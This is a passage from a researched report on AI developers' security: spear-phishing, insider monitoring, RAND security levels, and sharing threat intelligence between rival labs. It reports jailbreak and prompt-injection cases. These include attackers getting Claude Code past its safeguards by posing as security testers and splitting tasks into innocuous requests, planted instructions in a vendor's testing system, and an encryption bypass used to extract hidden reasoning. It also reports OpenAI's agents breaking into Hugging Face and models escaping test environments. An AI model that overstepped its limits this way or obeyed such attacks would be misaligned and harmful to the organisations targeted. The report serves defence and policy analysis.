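The damage now depends on what Priya's account can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, that should be only what her job requires.

Anthropic lists further controls for the systems that hold weights. A second employee must approve each access request, so an attacker would need to deceive or control two people. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which shortens the time an attacker can use a stolen session. The systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the login is valid. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave these environments.

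Anthropic says its model weights take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at, for example, 1 gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic has redacted some details of these controls for safety reasons, and outsiders can't tell from a list of controls how well they work together.

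Limits on outgoing data do little to protect research. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that some valuable techniques can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They found 44 ways of stealing such knowledge. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means restricting each area of research to the people who need it and keeping complete accounts of it in fewer places. This has a serious drawback for a company whose researchers learn from reading each other's work.

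Internal barriers can also fail. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman writes that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that they combined previously unknown software flaws with login details leaked online. An intruder with a comparable model could try the same from Priya's laptop. According to Brockman, OpenAI now aims to design its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once.

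### Watching the people inside

An outsider using an employee's account looks much like an employee who has decided to sell secrets. Both log in with valid credentials and view material the employee has no obvious reason to open. RAND, a US research organisation, observes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that defences against insiders therefore also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees.

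AI developers have been hiring people with experience of this work. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report of November 2026, writes that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and the head of corporate security it appointed in August 2025 had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

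Anthropic confirmed to the Financial Times that it vets its staff strictly and monitors for insider risk, but part of the newspaper's report relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Hiring and turnstiles are also weak evidence of results. A public count of the impostors or hijacked accounts that these teams have caught would be better evidence, but it would also help attackers work out what the teams had missed.

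### The investigation

Whether or not the attack succeeds, the security team has to find out who else received the message, who responded and what the intruder touched. Cloudflare published an unusually exact timeline of its response to one attack by text message. Employees began reporting the texts at 22:50 UTC, about a minute after the attackers started sending them. By 22:52 the team had verified that company devices could no longer open the fake page, and at 22:58 it warned all staff. The hosting provider took the page down at 23:26, and the team reset the leaked passwords at 23:37.

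To find the three employees, the team compared the list of people who had received texts with the login records, looking for attempts that used the right password but failed at the hardware key. From those attempts it learned the attackers' VPN addresses, browser and operating system, and it searched the rest of its logs for the same combination. Evidence from the attackers' server showed that they were also targeting other companies, and Cloudflare contacted those companies.

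Much of this depended on people reporting quickly. More than 90% of the reports that Cloudflare's team receives turn out to be harmless, but the company still encourages reporting. It didn't reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. Someone who expects punishment may keep quiet, and the investigation then starts hours late or not at all.

OpenAI uses its models to speed up the first stage. Brockman writes that the models sort almost all initial security alerts before a person looks at them. He adds that OpenAI is increasingly linking the models to automatic responses within set limits, while people still make the most consequential decisions. He doesn't say how often the models dismiss a real attack. This sorting also misses attacks that trigger no alert, as may happen with a relayed login.

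### Attackers who are also customers

Some attackers use AI developers' own models, as SweetSpecter did with ChatGPT, and their recorded requests give the developer evidence that a bank or a car manufacturer wouldn't have. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and worked on malware. In at least one case, someone reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address that had also been used to register a ChatGPT account.

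A security firm normally sees only the finished email, but OpenAI could see the users ask for a different tone, regional vocabulary or the name of a particular institution. The word "reportedly" suggests that OpenAI knew about the registration from its own records and learned about the phishing from someone else. If so, it needed both pieces of information to connect the two. The users' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks, but OpenAI mentions no AI developer among them. OpenAI closed the accounts and shared indicators with industry partners.

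Anthropic reported a larger case the following month. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. They got around its safeguards partly by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that it shut down the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared intelligence with the authorities. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. China's embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it at the time.

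It is hard to judge how reliable such detection is. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), which collects comments by security analysts, notes that Anthropic did not reveal how it discovered the campaign. One analyst, Jason Van der Schyff, argues that the attackers apparently divided their work into small, harmless-looking requests, so the model never had enough context to recognise the attack. A developer can review an account's entire history, which the model cannot do within a single session, but attackers can respond by spreading the work over many accounts.

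Attackers can also use another developer's model. The users in OpenAI's case had looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. If attackers download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it on their own computers, no developer has a record of their requests. Brockman puts such models only a few months behind the best in cyber capabilities. The most careful attackers have the strongest reason to switch, so the ones a developer catches on its own service may be less dangerous.

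Searching for attackers also means monitoring everyone else. Automated screening will flag some innocent people, such as a teacher who asks for sample phishing emails for a class, and an employee may then read their conversations. Keeping records longer makes it easier to reconstruct an attack but also leaves more private material for an intruder to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study provides a scale for judging these defences together. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, including social engineering. They worked with the experts to estimate which attackers could carry out each method, then set out the protection needed against five increasingly capable classes of attack.

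| Level | What a system at this level can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who invest moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

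Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 1 requires a second factor at login and basic staff training. Level 2 adds email security tools, hardware keys for sensitive actions, and a requirement to keep weights on servers and off employees' own machines. Level 3 also requires an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, and fewer people with access to the weights. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave.

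On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

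Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). RAND did not design its security levels for certification, so any rating depends partly on the rater's judgement.

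The claim about Anthropic is believable even without the unnamed sources. In its February risk report, Anthropic concedes that its protections do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, and that stopping them would take more security investment than it had made. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so by its own description Anthropic appears to fall somewhat short of it. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic made a similar admission in August and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The case against OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the two unnamed people.

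A developer rated at level 3 may still stop an email from a state-backed group, because RAND's scale measures the resources behind an operation, and states also run cheap ones. SweetSpecter's malware was unsophisticated, and the ordinary controls of level 2 might well have stopped it. The concern is that the same attackers could mount a stronger attack with much more time and money, perhaps by combining an email with an unknown software flaw, a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

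Protection against that kind of operation would be expensive. Rosen says developers would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified assessments of the threats they face, since companies cannot collect such intelligence on foreign states themselves.

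## What AI developers have shared with one another

An AI developer that has investigated an attack can publish what it learned, send indicators to selected companies, use the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, or have its security team contact another developer's team directly. Developers can be more candid in private, but outsiders can check less of what they share that way.

### Published threat reports

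Anyone, including attackers, can read a published report. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026.

At least one of these reports helped a competitor. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October report that also describes the phishing cluster above, OpenAI credits Anthropic with exposing an influence operation earlier that year. Anthropic's account let OpenAI link the operation to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Developers rarely disclose how they used a rival's information. However, this example concerns covert propaganda rather than spear-phishing, and OpenAI needed no confidential channel to get the information.

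OpenAI's October 2025 report gives no domain, IP address or file hash for any of its three cyber cases, but it does link two of them to activity identified by security firms. The Chinese-language phishing cluster overlapped with a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388, and some of the users' code resembled malware that both firms track. A Korean-language cluster overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that Trellix had reported. Defenders can look up that activity in the firms' own technical reports.

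OpenAI also sorts the attackers' requests into categories such as "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", which are too broad to build a detection rule on. Its description of the phishing emails is more useful, because another developer could put it into a staff warning the same day. The emails were short, formally polite messages from an invented academic, industry or conference contact, and some had implausible contact details in the signature.

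Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains more information that defenders can use. It uses Anthropic's own labels for groups but links one, GTG-20006, to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. It names that group's malware and, for several other groups, lists indicators such as the IP addresses they connected from.

Anthropic also explains that GTG-20006 got into cloud email accounts mainly through device code phishing. Many services let people log in on a device without a keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code into a web page on their phone. The attacker starts such a login and tricks the victim into entering the code, which logs in the attacker's device. A passkey doesn't help because the victim is using the genuine page. A developer that learns of the method can switch off this kind of login for staff who don't need it, and the fix still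 works if the attackers register new domains.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's access keys for several providers' models. The attacker then used similar techniques from the same infrastructure against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker tried to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. A warning from the first company could have helped the others, but only if it had arrived within hours or days. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on its cyber cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not say whether it contacted any of the targeted companies during those four days.

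Publication is too slow for that purpose. Anthropic's report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, so some of the indicators may have been nine months old when it appeared. GTG-20006 also ran AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a published hash may identify a file the attackers no longer use. Readers can search their own logs for a published domain and compare the findings with those of other security firms, but they can't inspect the account records on which both developers base most of their claims.

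### Indicators sent to "industry partners"

OpenAI shared "relevant indicators" with partners after each of its three cyber cases, but it doesn't name the partners or list the indicators. It could have given partners the email addresses that the attackers used to register accounts and the IP addresses they connected from, which a security firm would have trouble getting elsewhere.

A partner could be another AI developer, a cloud company, an email provider or a security firm. If OpenAI gives a phishing domain to a large email provider, and the provider blocks it for all its customers, every AI developer among them is protected without hearing from OpenAI or learning the source. For a simple indicator, this may work better than writing to each rival, since the provider can act on the domain at once and has far more customers than there are AI developers.

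Outsiders have almost no way to check this form of sharing. OpenAI doesn't say when it sent the indicators or whether the recipients found a match.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum announced its agreement on 28 March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they would exchange and to set up the necessary legal protections. Sharing is voluntary and, for now, restricted to members. It covers three categories:

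- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are threats of unauthorised access to frontier models, or of manipulation of them. Examples are threat actors, attack methods and cyber-threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

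The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, incident response and safety research, all related to safety or security. A member that learns how a rival's model failed may fix the same flaw in its own model, but presumably may not mention the failure to the rival's customers.

### Whether a phishing email qualifies

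The Forum says the agreement covers threats "unique to frontier AI", but phishing is not unique to any industry. The method used in the email to Priya about her Heron slides would work just as well on an engineer at a bank, so judged by its method, the email falls outside the agreement.

The phishing attempt may fall within the Forum's definition of a threat if it is judged by the attacker's aim. That definition includes unauthorised access to frontier models, and its examples include threat actors and cyber-threat indicators, which any phishing investigation produces. The permitted uses include developing indicators and profiling threat actors. If the attacker wanted Priya's login to reach the model weights, her company would have a good case for sharing both the domain and the workshop trick.

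On the first day, a security team has an email and a fake login page and can't tell whether the sender wanted model weights, customer records or the payroll. The phishing domain is most useful in the first few hours, so a team that waits to learn the sender's aim before sharing anything will often share too late.

SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI are hard to classify even in hindsight. The attackers may have been after research documents, and reading those would not count as access to a model. Proofpoint had also seen their malware used outside the AI industry, so the threat was not unique to AI. A cautious lawyer could therefore decide that an agreement on threats to AI developers does not cover these emails, even though they are the best-known phishing campaign against one.

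The members may well interpret the agreement more broadly than that. They and their lawyers defined its scope, and the Forum's public descriptions are only summaries. The Forum also argues, reasonably, that a short list of risks brings together the teams that work on them directly and keeps the information useful. Those teams are probably not the ones that defend staff accounts, because the people who train and test models and use reports of new jailbreaks don't usually run the mail filter that blocks phishing domains. The Forum says it chose risks that are hard to address through existing channels, and security firms already circulate phishing indicators every day.

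### The first year of the agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update of 16 February 2026, reports that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

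None of these examples involves a phishing campaign or an attempt on an employee's account. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes similar work with other developers through the Forum, on best practices and on threat models, which are accounts of how attackers might use AI and where they get stuck. All this work could make the models safer without helping Priya's security team.

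The Forum doesn't report in the update how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all of them contributed or one supplied most of the material, how fast warnings spread, or whether any warning stopped an attack. In February it wrote that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their security. In May it claimed that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no example either time.

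Secrecy about the content is justified because a list of known jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings sent and acted on each year without revealing much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found in November 2025 that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The update has since clarified this in part by naming some kinds of material, but outsiders still can't tell how much the members use the channel.

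Developers outside the Forum have no access to the channel. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not among the six members in June 2026, so an attacker who had failed at all six could have tried the same email on xAI, and the Forum's agreement did not provide for warning it. In February the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to them. It will have to choose carefully which companies to include, because its members accuse some of the most capable developers outside the Forum of copying their models.

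### Cooperation against distillation

The best-documented intelligence sharing between rival developers concerns adversarial distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them in the campaign Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

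Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It also wrote that it based some of its attributions partly on information from industry partners that had observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. These partners may have been cloud companies rather than rival AI developers.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, Hindustan Times). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

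Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg specifies what the companies shared with one another, but Anthropic's account of its investigation suggests some possibilities. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and in DeepSeek's case it noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Many of these clues don't stay useful for long, because new accounts replace the ones Anthropic bans. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That network also mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a rival that blocked every address on a shared list might also block innocent users.

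The pattern of requests is harder to change. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Another developer can search its own records for that pattern without receiving any addresses from Anthropic.

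After a campaign in July 2026, the developers had more specific information to share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes how the attackers tried to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record a model produces while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. OpenAI sends this record to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

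OpenAI counted 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI then shared its findings with the Forum and with government information-sharing channels. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to say more "for security reasons". Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

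The flaw fits the Forum's first category. It exists only in AI models, and OpenAI said that other developers' models had it too. But those developers may not have learned of it through the Forum. Independent researchers had tested the same kind of attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and could no longer carry it out after the companies acknowledged their report. Anthropic had also seen the attack directly, and in its September report it accused Moonshot of replaying Claude's saved reasoning in new sessions to recover the full text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's warning protected anyone, and OpenAI has not said when it sent the warning.

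Rivals can cooperate against distillation more easily than against phishing. Distillation attackers sign up as customers, so the evidence is in the developer's own account records, and the team that bans accounts can act on it. These attackers also have reason to use several developers' models at once, because each model has different strengths, whereas a spy who wants one company's research may never write to another. A cheap imitation of Claude could take customers from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic, but a stolen password at Anthropic doesn't obviously harm OpenAI. The cooperation on distillation is good evidence that these companies will use a common channel against a shared commercial threat, but much weaker evidence that they would use it to warn each other about phishing.

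### Direct contact and OpenAI's March 2025 statement

Security teams at competing companies can also call each other, much as Cloudflare contacted the other targets of the 2022 text messages. A call is fast and can include details that nobody would put in a document. The public learns of it only if one of the companies mentions it.

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI mentions one such exchange with a named company, Meta. The two companies shared information about scammers with each other, which contributed to further investigations and enforcement. Meta develops AI models, but it probably took part as the owner of WhatsApp, where some of the scammers were writing to their victims. OpenAI does not describe how the companies shared this information.

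OpenAI is the only AI developer known to have publicly claimed that it told others how attackers spear-phished its staff. It made the claim in a March 2025 statement and supported it with a link to its October 2024 report on SweetSpecter. OpenAI doesn't say what it told the other developers, which ones it told, or when.

The usefulness of any warning from OpenAI to its rivals would depend heavily on its date. A warning sent before Proofpoint published the indicators in May 2024 would have given them time to prepare for an attack that might have reached them the same week. By October the indicators had been public for five months, but it would still have been worth describing the attackers' trick, because it could work on any developer with a popular chatbot. OpenAI could also have described the attackers' requests to ChatGPT before it published them.

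No other developer appears to have confirmed publicly that it received anything. The closest corroboration comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which wrote in the same month that it had arranged briefings on lessons from its members' publications. These publications included OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and the Forum said it had helped to notify "researcher counterparts in other firms" about those reports. The October 2024 report falls within the year that the Forum was describing, so this may be the sharing that OpenAI meant. If so, the other developers were briefed on a document that they had already read or could soon read. This is also weak corroboration because OpenAI is one of the companies that support the Forum.

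OpenAI's claim may be true even though the other developers have said nothing about it. A recipient may have promised confidentiality, and a company that confirms a warning tells the attackers that it is watching for them. But developers have acknowledged one another's help in other cases, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's report on the influence operation, and a recipient would risk little by saying that it had received a warning about a campaign now more than two years old.

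The table sets out what is publicly known about each channel.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes | Start | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threat reports | Any reader | Names of groups, methods, some indicators | February 2024 (OpenAI); by March 2025 (Anthropic) | Strong: OpenAI credits an Anthropic report with helping it link two operations |
| Indicators to "industry partners" | Unnamed companies | Unspecified indicators | Unknown; in use by October 2025 | The senders' own statements |
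| FMF agreement | Six member firms | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | March 2025 | The Forum's statements, with examples but no counts |
| Cooperation on distillation through the FMF | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Bloomberg | Information for detecting distillation; details unknown | Reported in April 2026 | OpenAI's confirmation and unnamed sources |
| Direct contact between companies | OpenAI and Meta on scams; OpenAI and unnamed developers on spear-phishing | Information on scammers; tradecraft | Unknown; claimed in March 2025 for spear-phishing | OpenAI's statements; no known confirmation from a recipient on spear-phishing |

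## Three views on whether rival developers should pool their defences

AI developers have exchanged some information about their attackers, mostly on scams, jailbreaks and distillation. People disagree about whether they should exchange more, and whether they should do it among themselves. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum favour pooling among developers. A competitor's chief executive and several civil-liberties groups have raised objections that would count against such a pool. The information technology industry's sharing centre thinks existing bodies can handle the sharing. Hardly any of them were writing about phishing, so it is not obvious how far each argument applies to an email like the one Priya received.

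### The case for a pool of developers

No single document contains the whole argument, but its supporters have published all the parts:

1. The same attackers go after several AI developers. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats "adversaries seeking to undermine frontier model security" as a problem for the whole industry.
2. Each developer sees only part of what these attackers do. If developers pool their intelligence, each one "gains visibility into attack patterns and vulnerabilities that others have observed", according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI models.
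3. A model stolen from one developer can harm everyone. The Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that adversarial distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that state-linked attackers can then use the copy. A thief who had the weights themselves would be at least as well equipped.
4. Developers understand these threats best. The Frontier Model Forum assumes as much when it puts their technical teams in direct contact.
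5. Warnings should therefore travel fast between developers. In OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company describes sharing attackers' methods with other developers as a way "to strengthen our collective defenses". Amazon says it will use the Forum to share "threat patterns and indicators".

Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the broadest appeal. He writes in *The Defender's Window* that "No company can do this alone", and asks AI labs, security vendors, other businesses and software maintainers to share "validated findings, fixes, and practical playbooks". He wrote the essay a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He expects ordinary attackers to have similar capabilities within months, and thinks defenders can use AI to find and repair their weaknesses before then if they hurry.

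Most of Brockman's examples are flaws in software or its configuration, and none of his ten steps for defenders concerns phishing. Software flaws are almost ideal to share, because a flaw doesn't change when attackers learn that others know about it, and one good repair can work for every company that uses the program. But the Heron attacker can rewrite the email the same afternoon. Brockman's argument therefore applies less strongly to phishing, and mainly to the tradecraft.

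Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) provide some outside support in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which measures would do most for AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects informed opinion and does not measure what sharing achieves. The experts were also judging a system that would cover "AI labs, industry, and government", which is much wider than a pool of developers.

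Two of the premises are shaky when the threat is spear-phishing. In the clearest public case of an attacker moving quickly from one AI company to the next, a criminal attacked about thirty of them in four days, but he used planted instructions, not deceptive emails. No other developer has reported receiving SweetSpecter's request for help. It is also not clear that developers understand phishing best. They know more than anyone about jailbreaks of their own models, but Proofpoint had the malware analysis and the earlier campaigns to compare it with, and large email providers handle far more phishing than any AI developer.

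Whether a theft from one developer harms the others depends on what the attacker takes. OpenAI's competitors and their customers may all suffer if someone copies the weights of an OpenAI model that can find software flaws on its own, but not if someone steals OpenAI's payroll file. The case for pooling defences is strongest when a patient attacker wants weights or research and writes to one developer after another.

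### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the signatories, along with security firms such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare and the financial companies Visa, Mastercard and Citigroup. The signatories warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, links the letter to alarm over AI models that had escaped their test environments and broken into several organisations.

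The letter's signatories ask security companies and "technology partners" to share threat intelligence and tested playbooks, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) takes to mean sharing with one another. They ask governments to strengthen their existing channels with industry, and AI developers to give "credible threat assessments" to governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. They do not ask AI developers to share threat intelligence with each other, and the letter does not mention phishing.

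So the letter is good evidence that many companies want more threat intelligence shared, but it does little to show that they want a special channel for AI developers. If anything, its recommendations are closer to the view that developers should use existing channels.

Axios also pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and pledged no specific investments. They suggest measuring progress by counting the organisations protected, timing how quickly defenders contain attacks and checking whether fixes work, but they set no numerical targets for any of these. Perhaps a bank, a telecoms company and an AI developer could never have agreed on a deadline, but OpenAI or Anthropic could have added a promise of its own, such as sending other developers the indicators from any phishing attack on its staff within 24 hours. That would cost little money, and outsiders could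 later ask whether the company had kept its word.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, the group's director of federal AI policy, JB Branch, accuses the companies of paying lobbyists to weaken AI rules while asking the public to help with dangers the companies had created. He argues that a threat serious enough for urgent government action is serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". This criticism counts against relying on voluntary promises, as every existing arrangement between AI developers does. Sharing could still be worthwhile, because a hypocritical company can send a useful warning.

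### The case for wariness

Critics of cooperation between AI developers come from different directions, and probably none of them would sign the whole of the following argument:

1. The leading developers gain commercially when they write the industry's safety rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, makes this case in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026.
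2. Rivals with a private channel can use it to coordinate commercially. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants developers to cooperate more, but he discusses four dangers under competition law: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information.
3. Companies outside the arrangement fall behind. In The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, the objection is that rules designed around the leaders would choke newcomers and might handicap open-source models, which could become the leaders' most serious competition.
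4. Threat data can expose people who never agreed to its being shared. Privacy groups have objected to cyber threat sharing on this ground for more than a decade.
5. The public should therefore distrust private arrangements between the leaders. According to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Gomez thinks solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

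Gomez was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models together. Amodei also suggested that the US government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, Gomez thinks the leaders' calls for stricter safety could help preserve their lead, because they would set the standards for everyone else. Gomez was not the only person to speak of cartels. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) attributes the phrase "cartel-like policy" to Zack Kass, who used to work at OpenAI.

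Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, and disputes only who should write them. He supports his suspicion with two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status but never published criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later, he writes, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car manufacturers obtained a broad exemption from competition rules after arguing that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that their makers needed control over who could sell and service them.

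Gomez has an interest here too. Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, and it is not one of the Forum's six members.

### Whether Gomez's argument applies to phishing warnings

Gomez was writing about safety rules, not phishing indicators. A safety rule can prevent a company from releasing a product. But if Priya's employer tells a rival that a certain domain hosts a fake login page, neither company has to change what it sells, and the rival can ignore the message.

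In 2026 the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, suggested that US antitrust agencies judge cooperation between competitors by whether it is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude others or suppress innovation. Sharing the Heron domain does not affect output, prices or innovation, and lists of malicious IP addresses would be of little use for fixing prices.

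Gomez's precedents do help with the question of exclusion. A closed group could argue, as the car manufacturers did, that the material is too dangerous to share with anyone it hasn't approved. A company outside the group could still sell its models, but it would learn about new attacks later and might suffer a break-in that members avoided. Large customers such as banks might also start to ask whether a supplier belongs to the group, and membership would then help to win contracts.

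Open-weight developers have their own reason to want the warnings, even though nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. An attacker who took over an employee's account might be able to tamper with the next model before its release, and everyone who downloaded it would run the altered version. A security channel should include companies whose mistakes can affect so many users.

The worry about commercial coordination also becomes more serious when developers share more than indicators. To explain why the Heron email was convincing, Priya's employer might have to reveal that Heron exists and what it is for. The Forum's agreement also covers capabilities of concern. A report that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking is both a safety warning and news about a competitor's next product. Gomez's argument applies much better to this kind of information than to phishing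 domains.

The Frontier Model Forum answers that its scope is narrow, that it limits how shared information is used, and that it has legal and technical arrangements designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These safeguards seem enough for phishing indicators, which contain so little of commercial value. They are harder to accept on trust for information about capabilities, because an employee who learns that a rival's model has leapt ahead can't forget it when the company next discusses its own release date, whatever uses are permitted. An independent lawyer at the meetings, or an outside audit of a sample of messages, would be more reassuring than the Forum's own word.

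Open membership is the obvious answer to the charge of exclusion, but the credit-rating precedent suggests that the Forum's stated intention to expand is not enough. According to Gomez, the trouble with credit ratings began when the regulator failed to publish its requirements for newcomers. A developers' pool could avoid this with written conditions that a small company can meet, such as having a named security contact, a secure way to receive warnings and a promise to respect the sender's limits. It would also need a procedure for refusing an applicant such as Moonshot, because members would be very unlikely to tell a company they accuse of distillation how they detect it.

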